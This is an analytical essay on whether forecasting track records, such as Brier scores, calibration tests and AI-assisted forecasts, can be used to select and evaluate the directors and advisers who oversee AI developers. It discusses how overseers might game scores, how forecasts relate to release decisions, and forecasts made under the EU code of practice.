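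Suppose a director has forecast a 5% chance that the company will raise its cybersecurity rating this year, and new tests then suggest that it should. If the rating goes up, the director's Brier score on the question will be 0.9025. If the board delays the decision until January, it will be 0.0025, and if the board abolishes the rating, the question won't be scored. The director could easily have respectable reasons for wanting a delay, so colleagues would find it hard to tell whether the forecast had influenced the vote. In this case, scoring the director could make the company less safe.

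In a cruder example from prediction markets, some bettors threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would have lost them the bet, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Inside information can produce a good score even if the forecaster does nothing to influence the outcome. An employee who has seen a model's unpublished test results can give 99% to something that outsiders can only estimate. Access to good information is useful in an overseer, but it doesn't show that the person could interpret an ambiguous result, and they may lose that access when they change jobs.

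An outside judge could limit a director's influence by resolving questions with the definitions fixed on the day of the forecast, even if the company later changed its own. Inside information matters less if the board compares people with the same access, such as directors who read the same papers before a meeting. The simplest rule would ban forecasts about one's own company, but it would exclude the forecasts closest to a director's job. A reasonable compromise is to ask directors about similar events at other developers, where they have less influence and inside knowledge.

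### Spending a good reputation on one false forecast

An adviser could forecast honestly for years and then lie once, when a great deal depends on it. Suppose the adviser has made 200 forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.15. The adviser privately thinks a new model has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident, but wants the company to release it and so tells the board 2%. If the incident happens, that forecast will score 0.96, but the adviser's average will only rise to 0.154. If it doesn't happen, which the adviser thinks is 70% likely, the lie will slightly improve the average.

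The board could give more weight to important forecasts, so that a lie about a major release would hurt an adviser's score more. But then most of the score would depend on a few questions, and luck would matter more. Advocates of a public tracker for AI predictions have raised this danger, and think it is manageable if people spread their trust over many forecasters. For a major release, the board could also ask a second adviser who has nothing to gain from the decision, and have both explain their numbers. This takes time and money, but a scoring rule can't replace it, because the lie may do its damage before anyone resolves the question.

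### Having an AI system answer

A candidate can also have an AI system do the forecasting, which takes very little effort or patience, unlike most of these tricks. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources cited. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At $8 each, a candidate could buy forecasts on 100 questions for $800.

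By late 2026, the best of these systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several AI models, and has another model combine them.

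Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and that the newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

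The objection weakens the evidence from ForecastBench, but probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusual mix of certain and uncertain market questions, and found that correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006. Metaculus avoids the problem by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same questions. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best systems fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 that summer. A lead of 20 points is roughly like giving 60% to something that happened when the other side gave it 49%, while for a lead of 0.26 the other side would have given it 59.8%.

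The best individual professionals still outperform AI systems. In the summer contest, four of the ten beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament between people and AI systems. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies and describes these results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. Hatch would add that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI developers to a contest on the same questions, at the same time and under the same rules, but says that none has accepted.

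Whether AI systems or superforecasters forecast better hardly matters to a board that lets candidates take the test at home, because an AI system slightly worse than a superforecaster is still far better than most candidates for a directorship. An ignorant candidate can now pay for forecasts that are well calibrated and also discriminate well, whereas before they needed the mathematicians' randomised strategy and thousands of forecasts just to be sure of looking well calibrated. Good scores on an unsupervised test therefore show little more than that somebody had access to a good system.

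Supervision helps with short tests, such as the urn and lottery tasks in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which people could do in a room without phones or computers. But nobody can supervise a person for the months or years it takes to build a track record. A supervised forecast also leaves out the research that makes a forecast good, so it would test something quite unlike an overseer's work. Older records are more reliable evidence of a person's own ability, because AI systems were still clearly behind the best people in mid-2025. Those records will become less useful as they age, and younger candidates won't have them.

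### Is it good judgment to use AI well?

A board could instead allow everyone to use AI. Directors will have these systems in office, and de Neufville says the best human forecasters already use them for research. Someone who refused to use them would probably forecast worse. Using them well also takes some skill. De Neufville has seen AI forecasters fail to read certain web pages, misapply probability and rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and a careful user would catch some of these mistakes.

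The most valuable part of that skill may be knowing when not to trust the AI's answer. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but finds much less evidence about conditional ones, such as how a policy would affect the chance of a crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. AI systems and leading human forecasters have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by the end of the year, but AI did solve one. An overseer's questions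 are often both conditional and about AI, such as how likely a serious incident is if the company releases a model now instead of in six months.

A person who submits an AI system's forecasts unchecked shows no judgment, but may get the same score as someone who checked every one. To tell them apart, the board could give all candidates the same AI forecasts and score only how much they improve them. But if the AI's probabilities are typically off by only five percentage points, even a candidate who corrected every error would need well over a thousand questions to show that they had improved the forecasts.

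Changing the AI's answer isn't always a sign of judgment either. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause its writer supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The writer decided the question was outside the range such systems handle well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged their worldview. A director in the same position could record the AI's forecast, their own, and the reason for the difference. One disagreement would prove nothing, but after a few dozen the board could start to see whether the director tended to correct the AI's mistakes or just rejected unwelcome answers.

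## Do good forecasters make good governance decisions?

A director can make accurate, honest and independent forecasts and still vote the wrong way. A forecast gives the probability of an accident. The director also has to judge how bad the accident would be, weigh that against the downsides of avoiding it, and vote accordingly, perhaps against a determined chief executive.

### A better score and a worse decision

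Suppose a serious accident would do 50 times as much harm as delaying a model's release, and the delay would give engineers time to remove the danger. The board should delay if the probability of an accident is above 1 in 50, or 2%, because the expected harm of releasing now is then greater than the harm of delaying. The true probability is 3%, but the directors don't know that. One estimates 1% and another estimates 15%.

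| | First director | Second director |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | 1% | 15% |
| Expected Brier score above the best possible | (0.01 − 0.03)² = 0.0004 | (0.15 − 0.03)² = 0.0144 |
| Decision | Release | Delay |
| Expected loss | 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 | 1 |

The first director's forecasting error adds only a thirty-sixth as much to the Brier score as the second's, but it leads to a loss 50% larger. This is because the Brier score depends on how far each estimate is from 3%, while the decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 2%.

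The Brier score is related to the quality of decisions, but it averages over many kinds of them. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 1 and a delay causes a loss of c, where c is between 0 and 1. A director who puts the probability of an accident at q will delay whenever q is above c. If the true probability is p, this is a mistake only when c lies between p and q, and the expected loss from the mistake is the gap between p and c. Averaged evenly over all values of c, the loss is (q − p)²/2, exactly half of the expected Brier penalty for stating q instead of p. The score is therefore a fair guide for someone who will face every threshold c equally often. The first director would choose wrongly at thresholds between 1% and 3%, and the second at thresholds between 3% and 15%, a much wider range. But a board that votes on severe accidents mostly faces low thresholds, and the threshold here was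 2%, where only the first director would choose wrongly.

An organiser could instead score each forecast by the loss from acting on it. A forecast above 2% would score a loss of 1, and a forecast below 2% would score a loss of 50 if an accident followed and 0 otherwise. Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by misstating their beliefs, and the rule correctly ranks the second director higher. However, it gives forecasts of 3% and 90% the same score, the results depend heavily on a few accidents, and everyone must agree beforehand that an accident counts as a loss of 50.

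Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) accept in *False Dichotomy Alert* that organisers may need scores that reflect what decision-makers care about. They mention the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that happened. It wouldn't help here, because the first director would have the lower expected penalty, at 0.013 compared with 0.080 for the second.

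This is no reason to prefer pessimists. Suppose a company plans ten releases, nine with a true risk of 0.5% and one with a risk of 3%. A director who always says 15% would delay all ten, for a loss of 10, while one who always says 1% would release all ten, for an expected loss of 9 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 3.75. Releasing the nine safer ones and delaying the other would be best, with an expected loss of 3.25.

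An exact forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A director who correctly forecasts 3% but gives in to the chief executive and votes for release has the same expected loss, 1.5, as the one who forecast 1%.

### Where to set the alarm

Tetlock and colleagues call superforecasting "value-neutral" because it doesn't determine how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more real threat. In their hypothetical example, loosely based on the Good Judgment Project, a superforecaster could catch 50% of real threats while raising false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. Catching 84% of threats would increase those false alarm rates to 50% and 67%.

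The choice of alarm level can matter more than the forecaster's skill. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 releases, 35 of which would each cause an accident unless delayed. Each accident does 50 units of harm, and each delay does 1.

| Who raises the alarm | Catches 50% of threats | Catches 84% of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | Total loss 1,047 | Total loss 792 |
| Ordinary forecaster | Total loss 1,192 | Total loss 956 |

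Delaying every release would result in a loss of 1,000. The superforecaster who sounds the alarm too rarely therefore does worse than a regulator who delays every release without reading forecasts, and also worse than an ordinary forecaster with a better alarm level. Skill still helps, since the superforecaster does better than the ordinary forecaster at either alarm level.

Tetlock and colleagues want analysts to supply the probabilities and policymakers to decide what probability is high enough to act on. Directors and regulators often have to do both, and may disagree about the threshold even when they agree about the probability. If an accident caused a loss of 20 instead of 50, the threshold would be 5%, and releasing at a risk of 3% would be right. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 50, of which the company bears 10 and the public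 bears the rest. A director who counted only the company's losses would approve any release with a risk below 10%, and no one could tell this from the director's forecasting record.

### Yes-or-no questions and extreme losses

The release example treats every serious accident as equally harmful, but real accidents range from embarrassing to catastrophic. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish predictions with a yes-or-no result from exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the size of the event. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, complains that economists and decision scientists too often substitute yes-or-no predictions for exposures.

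One of Taleb's examples, retold by the investment professionals' association CAIA, is the bank Morgan Stanley. In 2007, before property prices began to fall, the bank tried to protect itself against a "collapse" without allowing for the range of possible sizes. It would have scored well on a forecasting question about whether prices would fall, but its hedges were suited to a modest decline, and it lost $10 billion in the larger one that came.

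A director could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose two models each have a 3% chance of causing a serious accident. With the first model, every accident causes a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 1.5. With the second, 99 accidents in 100 cause a loss of 10 and the other causes a loss of 10,000. The average is about 110 per accident, so the expected loss is 3.3. A forecast of 3% is exactly right for both models, and a forecaster's score wouldn't improve if they noticed that the second is more than twice as dangerous. A director who missed this would be slow to learn it from experience, because the worst accident would happen about once in 3,300 releases.

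In 2022 Taleb and other researchers called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon resolve, and never aimed to assess extreme risks. They compare the complaint to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. But they concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can judge rare extremes, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect their advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

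Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb's approach needs probabilities. Taleb and colleagues want strong precautions against disasters that could spread through a whole system, but agree that some alarms are frivolous. To separate those from serious ones, someone has to judge how likely each disaster is. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. As an example, Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in late 2019 after raising the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A president who considered only the severity of a pandemic would have had no reason to react to the change.

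A board could take account of both arguments by asking directors to estimate the probability of several levels of harm, such as an accident costing more than $10 million, $1 billion or $100 billion. Their answers would show whether they had thought about the worst cases, though it would be a very long time before scoring could show whether the $100 billion estimates were any good.

### Finance chiefs and their companies

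Nobody has compared the forecasting records of people who oversee AI with the quality of their decisions. The closest evidence comes from company executives, who make forecasts and have to act on them.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) analysed quarterly surveys of US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing it. The actual return fell within the range in only 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

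The 13,346 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same number, and a decade has only ten separate years of returns. This decade also included the crash of 2008. The width of the ranges is more convincing evidence, since they spanned 14.5 percentage points on average, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives the researchers approached replied, so the typical finance chief may be more or less overconfident than those who did.

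Executives who are overconfident about the stock market also seem to be overconfident about their own work. In a 2007 survey, 331 executives gave ranges for both stock market returns and the returns on their own companies' projects. Executives whose one-year market ranges were one standard deviation narrower gave project ranges about 0.4 standard deviations narrower. This is some of the best evidence for testing future decision-makers with general calibration questions, but the relationship is far too weak to identify which individuals are overconfident in their jobs.

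Companies also invested more when their finance chiefs were more confident about their ten-year forecasts. If a chief's range for ten-year returns was one standard deviation narrower, the company invested about 0.6 percentage points more of its assets each year, compared with an average of 8.7%. Narrow one-year ranges had no clear link with investment but went with slightly more debt. Ben-David and colleagues also found that after a new finance chief arrived, investment rose more if the newcomer gave narrow ten-year ranges. They say they can't show that overconfidence caused the extra investment, since a company that plans to expand may look for a confident finance chief. They also didn't show that the extra investment was a mistake.

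Experience helped these executives a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individuals through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The executives' average prediction of the market was about right, and they widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges stayed far too narrow overall. A director who is surprised by the result of one forecast may likewise become more cautious without becoming well calibrated.

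### Do companies that forecast well perform better?

Studies of whole companies address the question more directly because they measure results. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of more than 20,000 British companies from 2017 and 2020. The companies predicted their own sales and the growth of the British economy, and answered questions about how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff. Companies that made larger errors on either forecast went on to have weaker employment growth and were less likely to survive. Those that made larger errors on their own sales also had weaker profit growth.

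Companies at the 90th percentile of the management score forecast their own sales growth about 3.5 percentage points more accurately than those at the 10th, when the average error was 17.4 points. Their forecasts for the national economy were only 0.28 points more accurate, when the average error was 5.9 points. Good management therefore seems to help companies much more with forecasts about their own business, for which they have better information.

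Bloom and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The link between sales forecasts and performance is especially hard to interpret, because a company that unexpectedly loses its main customer will miss its forecast and perform badly for the same reason. Forecasts of the national economy avoid this problem, since one company's misfortune hardly affects the economy. But a company with a capable chief executive and good data might forecast the economy well, choose good products and treat its customers well, even if its forecasting didn't cause the other two.

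*Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) partly rules out that explanation. It uses forecasts of Japan's economic growth from about 1,000 listed companies between 1989 and 2015 to compare each company with itself in different years. Companies earned lower profits after a larger error, whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the pattern was stronger in companies whose sales depended more on the state of the economy. This is what one would expect if bad forecasts led companies to hire and invest too much or too little. The comparison controls for lasting differences between companies, but not for temporary problems, such as a bad year in the planning department, that could harm both forecasts and profits.

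These studies make it plausible that accurate forecasting helps organisations achieve their aims, but they mostly measure commercial success. An AI company could use excellent forecasts to release its models at the most profitable moment while leaving the public to bear most of the risk, and it would still count as a success in this kind of data.

### When central bankers overruled their staff

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, is a closer parallel to an expert board. Its members see the central bank staff's economic forecasts before publishing their own, so they ought to be able to match the staff's accuracy and sometimes exceed it.

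A 2008 study by the economists Christina and David Romer compared forecasts of inflation and unemployment by the US Federal Reserve's policy committee (the FOMC) with those of its staff. According to Ellison and Sargent's summary in *A defence of the FOMC* (2009), the staff's forecasts had smaller errors, and the best combination of the two sets gave the committee's forecasts essentially no weight. The differences between the two sets also helped to predict the committee's policy, so its members may have been acting on their worse forecasts. The Romers suggested that staff present policy options with a forecast for each, and that the committee choose between the options without debating the forecasts.

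Ellison and Sargent defend the committee by arguing that its published forecasts may have been worst-case scenarios rather than predictions. A committee that doubts its staff's model might work out how things could go badly wrong, then choose a policy that would still be tolerable if they did. Its published worst cases would then be less accurate than the staff's forecasts, but they would explain its policy. One objection is that the committee usually forecast more inflation but less unemployment than the staff, which sounds optimistic. Ellison and Sargent answer that in their model, high inflation combined with low unemployment can be a sign of worse trouble later. This makes their explanation possible but doesn't show that the committee actually reasoned this way.

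Later evidence is more favorable to the committee. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that in more recent years its members had improved on the staff's forecasts, especially when the economy was weak or uncertain. Perhaps experienced people add most when conditions differ from the past data behind the staff's models. If so, that is encouraging for AI boards, which rarely have much relevant past data.

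Anyone who scores directors' forecasts needs to know what the directors meant by their numbers. The director who said 15% in the release example might have believed the risk was 3% and named a higher figure to be safe. The Brier score would penalise this caution as if the director had misjudged the risk. A board can avoid this confusion by asking directors for both the risk they expect and the risk they think the company should prepare for, and scoring only the first.

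The Romers' proposal also suggests that a board may not need outstanding forecasters as directors. It could get probabilities from specialists or AI systems and choose directors for their ability to question and act on them. The directors would still need to know when to distrust a forecast, and Binder and Wetzel's results suggest this matters most in unusual times.

### The Sabisky case

By early 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, had appealed for "weirdos and misfits" to apply for jobs in government. One recruit was Andrew Sabisky, a contractor who had described himself as a superforecaster (BBC, *Andrew Sabisky*).

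The Mail on Sunday reported statements posted online under Sabisky's name in 2014 and 2016, according to Reuters' *UK PM's adviser quits after backlash over IQ comments* (2020). CNN's *Boris Johnson's adviser who voiced support for eugenics has resigned* (2020) lists among his past comments a claim that black Americans have lower IQs than white Americans and a suggestion that compulsory contraception could prevent a "permanent underclass". Sabisky resigned on February 17, complaining of "media hysteria" about old posts and saying he did not want to distract from the government's work. Cummings told reporters to read Tetlock's book on superforecasting instead of listening to political pundits.

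The government could not have learned about these statements, or how the public would react to them, from even a verified record of accurate forecasts. An overseer has power over other people and has to keep their trust. A forecasting score doesn't measure how the overseer regards those people or whether they will accept the overseer's authority. Ordinary vetting is better suited to assessing these things. Woodcock, in *This isn’t the end for Dominic Cummings’ Whitehall shake-up*, describes the hiring as an attempt to bypass the civil service's standard recruitment procedures.

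Sabisky's case proves nothing about forecasters in general. Advisers with conventional careers also resign over old remarks, and "superforecaster" was his own description of himself. He left before anyone outside the government could judge the quality of his advice. Tetlock told the BBC that superforecasting shouldn't be associated with any particular political view, and that most people would want their leaders to have the most accurate estimates of each option's consequences.

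### Forecasts about the option not chosen

Estimates of each option's consequences are also the hardest to score. Suppose a board is choosing between releasing a model now and waiting six months. A director gives a 5% chance of a serious accident if the company releases it now and a 1% chance if it waits. The board waits, and no accident happens. Only the 1% estimate can be scored, because the company didn't release the model right away. A director who had said 50% and 1% would get the same score, although the board waited because of the gap between the first director's two estimates.

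This lets directors exaggerate without being caught, in addition to the influence they already have over the events they predict. If the board waits whenever a director sees a large benefit in waiting, the director's alarming forecasts about immediate release will never be tested, while the reassuring ones will. A director who always favours delay can therefore give an alarming forecast of 50% every time without harming their record.

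In theory, the board could solve this by leaving some decisions to chance. Suppose it usually follows the director's advice to wait but releases the model anyway in a random 10% of cases. If it counted each of those results ten times, to stand in for the cases in which it waited, honest forecasts would again get the best expected score. With the earlier losses of 1 for a delay and 50 for an accident, releasing at a true risk of 5% has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for waiting (1 for the delay and 0.5 for the remaining risk). The random releases would therefore add only 0.1 to the expected loss per decision. At a true risk of 20%, they would add 0.85, and no responsible board would deliberately run such a risk to check a director's forecast. The board would also need about 140 releases at a 5% risk and 140 at a 1% risk for the expected difference in accident rates to reach two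 standard errors.

Companies can run safer experiments on common and limited harms. A developer could give a new model to a random half of its business customers and compare fraud or complaints between the two groups. This comparison doesn't work for an accident that could harm everyone, including people who never used the model. Tetlock and colleagues note that for the largest risks, we have only one run of history to learn from and will never know how lucky we have been to avoid a third world war.

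As with long-range warnings, the board may still be able to test the director's reasons. The director could forecast how many serious faults the staff will find during the six-month delay and whether they will fix them before release. If the staff find none, the case for the delay looks weaker, though waiting may still have been a sensible precaution.

### Has forecasting improved any important decision?

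In 2026 a public argument began over whether the effort put into forecasting had done any good. The critic who started it had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market website, and had also made money on other markets. The critic estimated that effective altruist donors had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and asked what it had achieved. Animal welfare campaigners can point to hens no longer in cages, and malaria charities to lives saved, but the critic knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. The critic suspected that forecasting stayed popular because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

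In reply, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute pointed to its largely confidential work with AI developers and government agencies. In one public example, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for better AI tests and cited the XPT in its announcement. Participants in that tournament had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects didn't depend much on those scores. The institute heard that these forecasts had helped to prompt the invitation. The chief executive admitted that forecasting still had far less influence than the institute had hoped, and said that think tanks, whose effects are also hard to measure, would be a fair comparison.

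Other participants objected that influencing a decision isn't the same as improving it. One thought that AI developers' scaling policies were already poor, and that advice from an institute whose superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. The institute's chief executive answered that its work on these policies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. That addresses the specific complaint, but a company that changes its policy after reading a forecast has shown only that it paid attention. Judging whether the new policy is better would require knowing what would have happened under the old one.

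A randomised trial could help, for instance one that gives forecasts to some teams of officials but not others and compares their decisions. One researcher in the discussion, who works with a social science forecasting platform, knew of no such trial but was working on one. Until there are results, the critic is right that the public evidence is thin. But the lack of a proven success is only weak evidence that forecasts don't help, because few kinds of policy advice have ever been tested this way.

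A more basic problem, according to people who have tried to bring forecasting into government, is that many leaders don't use the forecasts they already have. The head of the Swift Centre, which trains organisations in forecasting, was a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury and recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. The former adviser says that a briefing with a bare percentage in it would probably be sent back to its writer as too technical before a minister saw it. Most policy officials who were asked about large forecasting reports laughed and said they had no time to read them. The former adviser adds that even organisations that promote forecasting seldom use it for their own decisions.

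Senior officials also often didn't know which risks to think about. Developers of AI forecasting tools told the former official that their users had a similar problem, and wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. An overseer who is good at noticing what to ask may therefore be more useful than one whose forecasts are slightly more accurate.

The former official thinks probabilities are useful mainly because they expose disagreements that vague words hide. The head of a training organisation has an interest in saying that the process matters more than the score, but the release example supports the point. If one director writes down 1% and another 15%, their colleagues have a reason to ask what each of them knows before anyone votes. The second director may have read about a similar accident at another company, or the first may know that the engineers have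 already fixed the fault.

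## How would a forecasting requirement for AI overseers work?

Suppose an AI developer requires each of its nine directors to answer 60 forecasting questions a year during a three-year term. The directors shouldn't choose the questions, because they could pick easy ones, and neither should the managers they oversee. An outside organisation could write the questions and judge the outcomes. Sarma and colleagues, who support forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI, want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Directors could still propose questions, since noticing what to ask is a large part of their job.

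Every director would have to answer every question by the same date. AI Futures Project lets people choose which parts of its 2026 survey to answer, which suits volunteers but would make directors' scores hard to compare. At half an hour per question, the scheme would take each director 30 hours a year. With many more questions, directors would probably hand the work to their assistants.

The questions also have to resolve early enough to be useful. If the outside organisation asks five a month, each takes six months to resolve, and the company decides on reappointments six months before the term ends, only 120 of the 180 will have outcomes by then.

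Directors could use any help, including AI systems, because they will have that help when they vote. The outside organisation would record one AI system's forecast on every question and compare each director's forecasts with the AI system's, their colleagues' and a simple trend line. It would use these comparisons instead of a fixed pass mark, because whether a director passed would depend mostly on how hard that year's questions were. Individual answers would stay sealed, but the company would publish the board's combined record each year.

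A director with a poor score would first get a private conversation and training. After a second bad year, the board could ask for another person's estimate whenever that director's view was likely to decide a vote. Dismissing a director over two years of poor scores would be hard to justify.

### What 180 answers could show

Under the formula N = 4/d², 180 independent questions can distinguish a director whose probabilities are exactly right from one whose probabilities are off by d = √(4/180), or about 15 percentage points. The second director would have to be off by about 21 points for there to be an 80% chance of seeing a clear gap. With only the 120 questions available at reappointment, the 15-point figure rises to 18.

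Linked questions make this much worse. If the gaps between two directors' scores have a correlation of 0.1 within each year and none between years, the 180 questions provide only as much information as about 26 independent ones, and d rises to 39 points. If the question writers could reduce the correlation to 0.01, for instance by limiting how many questions depend on the pace of AI progress, d would be about 19 points.

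The scheme could still expose gross overconfidence. Suppose a director gives a 90% probability to each of 20 events a year, and 42 of the 60 happen over the three-year term. For a calibrated director, an average of 54 would happen, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Even if the outcomes had a correlation of 0.1 within each year, the shortfall would be about three standard deviations. But if 51 of the 60 events had happened, nobody could tell whether the director was slightly overconfident or slightly unlucky.

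Ranking the board's directors by score would be a mistake. If all nine were equally good forecasters and their luck was independent, there would still be about a 54% chance that the best and worst scores differed by more than two standard errors. A newspaper that obtained the ranking would probably report that gap as a large difference in judgment.

### Lawsuits, headlines and famous colleagues

A director who writes down an 8% chance of a serious incident and then votes for release may have to explain that number in court. Writing 2% instead would feel safer, and this one false forecast would worsen the director's expected average score over 180 questions by only 0.00002.

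The evidence that directors would do this is indirect. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI developers may be reluctant to measure or share how far AI has automated their own research, partly because they fear the consequences for regulation and their reputation. Directors could easily have similar fears. Sealing the forecasts keeps them out of the press, but a court might order the company to hand them over. A written estimate could also help a director's defence by showing that they had considered the risk. A company would therefore need legal advice before promising confidentiality.

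Directors may also hide their views because a colleague is more eminent. If nine directors each have a typical error of 15 points and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 5 points. If they partly copy a famous scientist on the board, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error rises to about 11 points. The directors' agreement would look reassuring even though their average forecast was less accurate.

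AI safety researchers have argued about this problem. One thinks people should mostly say what their own reasoning suggests, even if this makes them less accurate on average, because others learn more that way and a group in which everyone defers can end up repeating one person's opinion. A critic replied that independent reasoning doesn't prevent groupthink either, since people's social circles affect which counterarguments they look for. The critic suggested arguing from one's own view but giving some weight to other people's views when acting.

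A board could collect two forecasts from each director, one before any discussion and one after the director has read everyone's reasons without their names. Scoring both would show whether the discussion had helped. The outside organisation should not tell directors who has the best score, because they may copy that person, whose lead could be luck.

### Forecasts that developers already make

AI developers already make some forecasts under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to meet certain obligations in the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. Each company that signs divides a risk, such as help with cyberattacks, into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It then estimates when it will have a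 model above the highest tier its models have reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on forecasts made with other developers, but it has to explain its assumptions.

The company gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the document, reviews it at least once a year after releasing a model, and logs any changes. The AI Office will therefore build up a dated series of forecasts from each company. The measures don't require anyone to score these forecasts, but the AI Office could do so as models reach the higher tiers. With ten companies and the four risks that the code names (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation), it would have 40 forecasts to compare each year. However, because companies would make the forecasts, they would be weak evidence of any one director's judgment. Each company also defines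 its own tiers, so it has some control over how its forecasts turn out.

Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may use words such as "unlikely", which nobody can score. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin for uncertainties, and the code's examples include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This suggests that a company could respond to a board's poor record without punishing anyone, by adjusting the board's next forecast according to how its earlier ones turned out.

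Some developers have also used forecasts in their safety policies. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework covered both models that had reached the company's highest danger level and models it expected to reach that level. Anthropic has made informal predictions about whether a model would cross a danger threshold before the next round of testing.

Outside forecasters have also helped with such thresholds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $358,850 grant for the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" evaluations, which test for abilities that would call for stronger safeguards.

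### Questions closest to an overseer's work

A director's questions should focus more on the company's risks than on AI test scores in general. The table gives an example of each of the four most relevant kinds.

| Subject | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Will the company report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its models to the AI Office within six months? | Such events are rare, and reports may be confidential |
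| Evaluation results | Will the next model solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours? | The company chooses the tests |
| Safeguard failures | Will outside testers get forbidden weapons advice from the new model within two weeks? | The answer depends on the testers' skill and effort |
| Missed safety commitments | Will the company's next yearly review list any failure to follow its own safety framework? | The company writes the review |

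Questions about incidents are easier to resolve where companies have to file reports. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they would give directors more to learn from. A company's report on a serious incident under the code should include any patterns it finds in near misses.

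The eight-hour threshold for hacking comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the code. The threshold is precise enough to forecast, as long as the company also decides in advance which challenges to use and how hard its staff will try to get the model to succeed.

Questions about broken promises are the hardest to write. One researcher wanted to ask whether leading developers would break their safety commitments, but found many of the commitments too vague. Anthropic, for example, had promised security that would make it "unlikely" for certain attackers to steal its models, without saying how unlikely or in whose opinion. The researcher counted only actions that a company said it "will" or "shall" take, or would "commit to", as a condition for continuing development or release. A commitment would count as broken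 if the company formally weakened it, or if credible evidence showed that the company hadn't done what it promised.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored developers' frameworks between 8% and 34% and found the same problem more widely, reporting that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A board that had to forecast its own company's compliance would soon discover which commitments were too vague to check, and could have management rewrite them.

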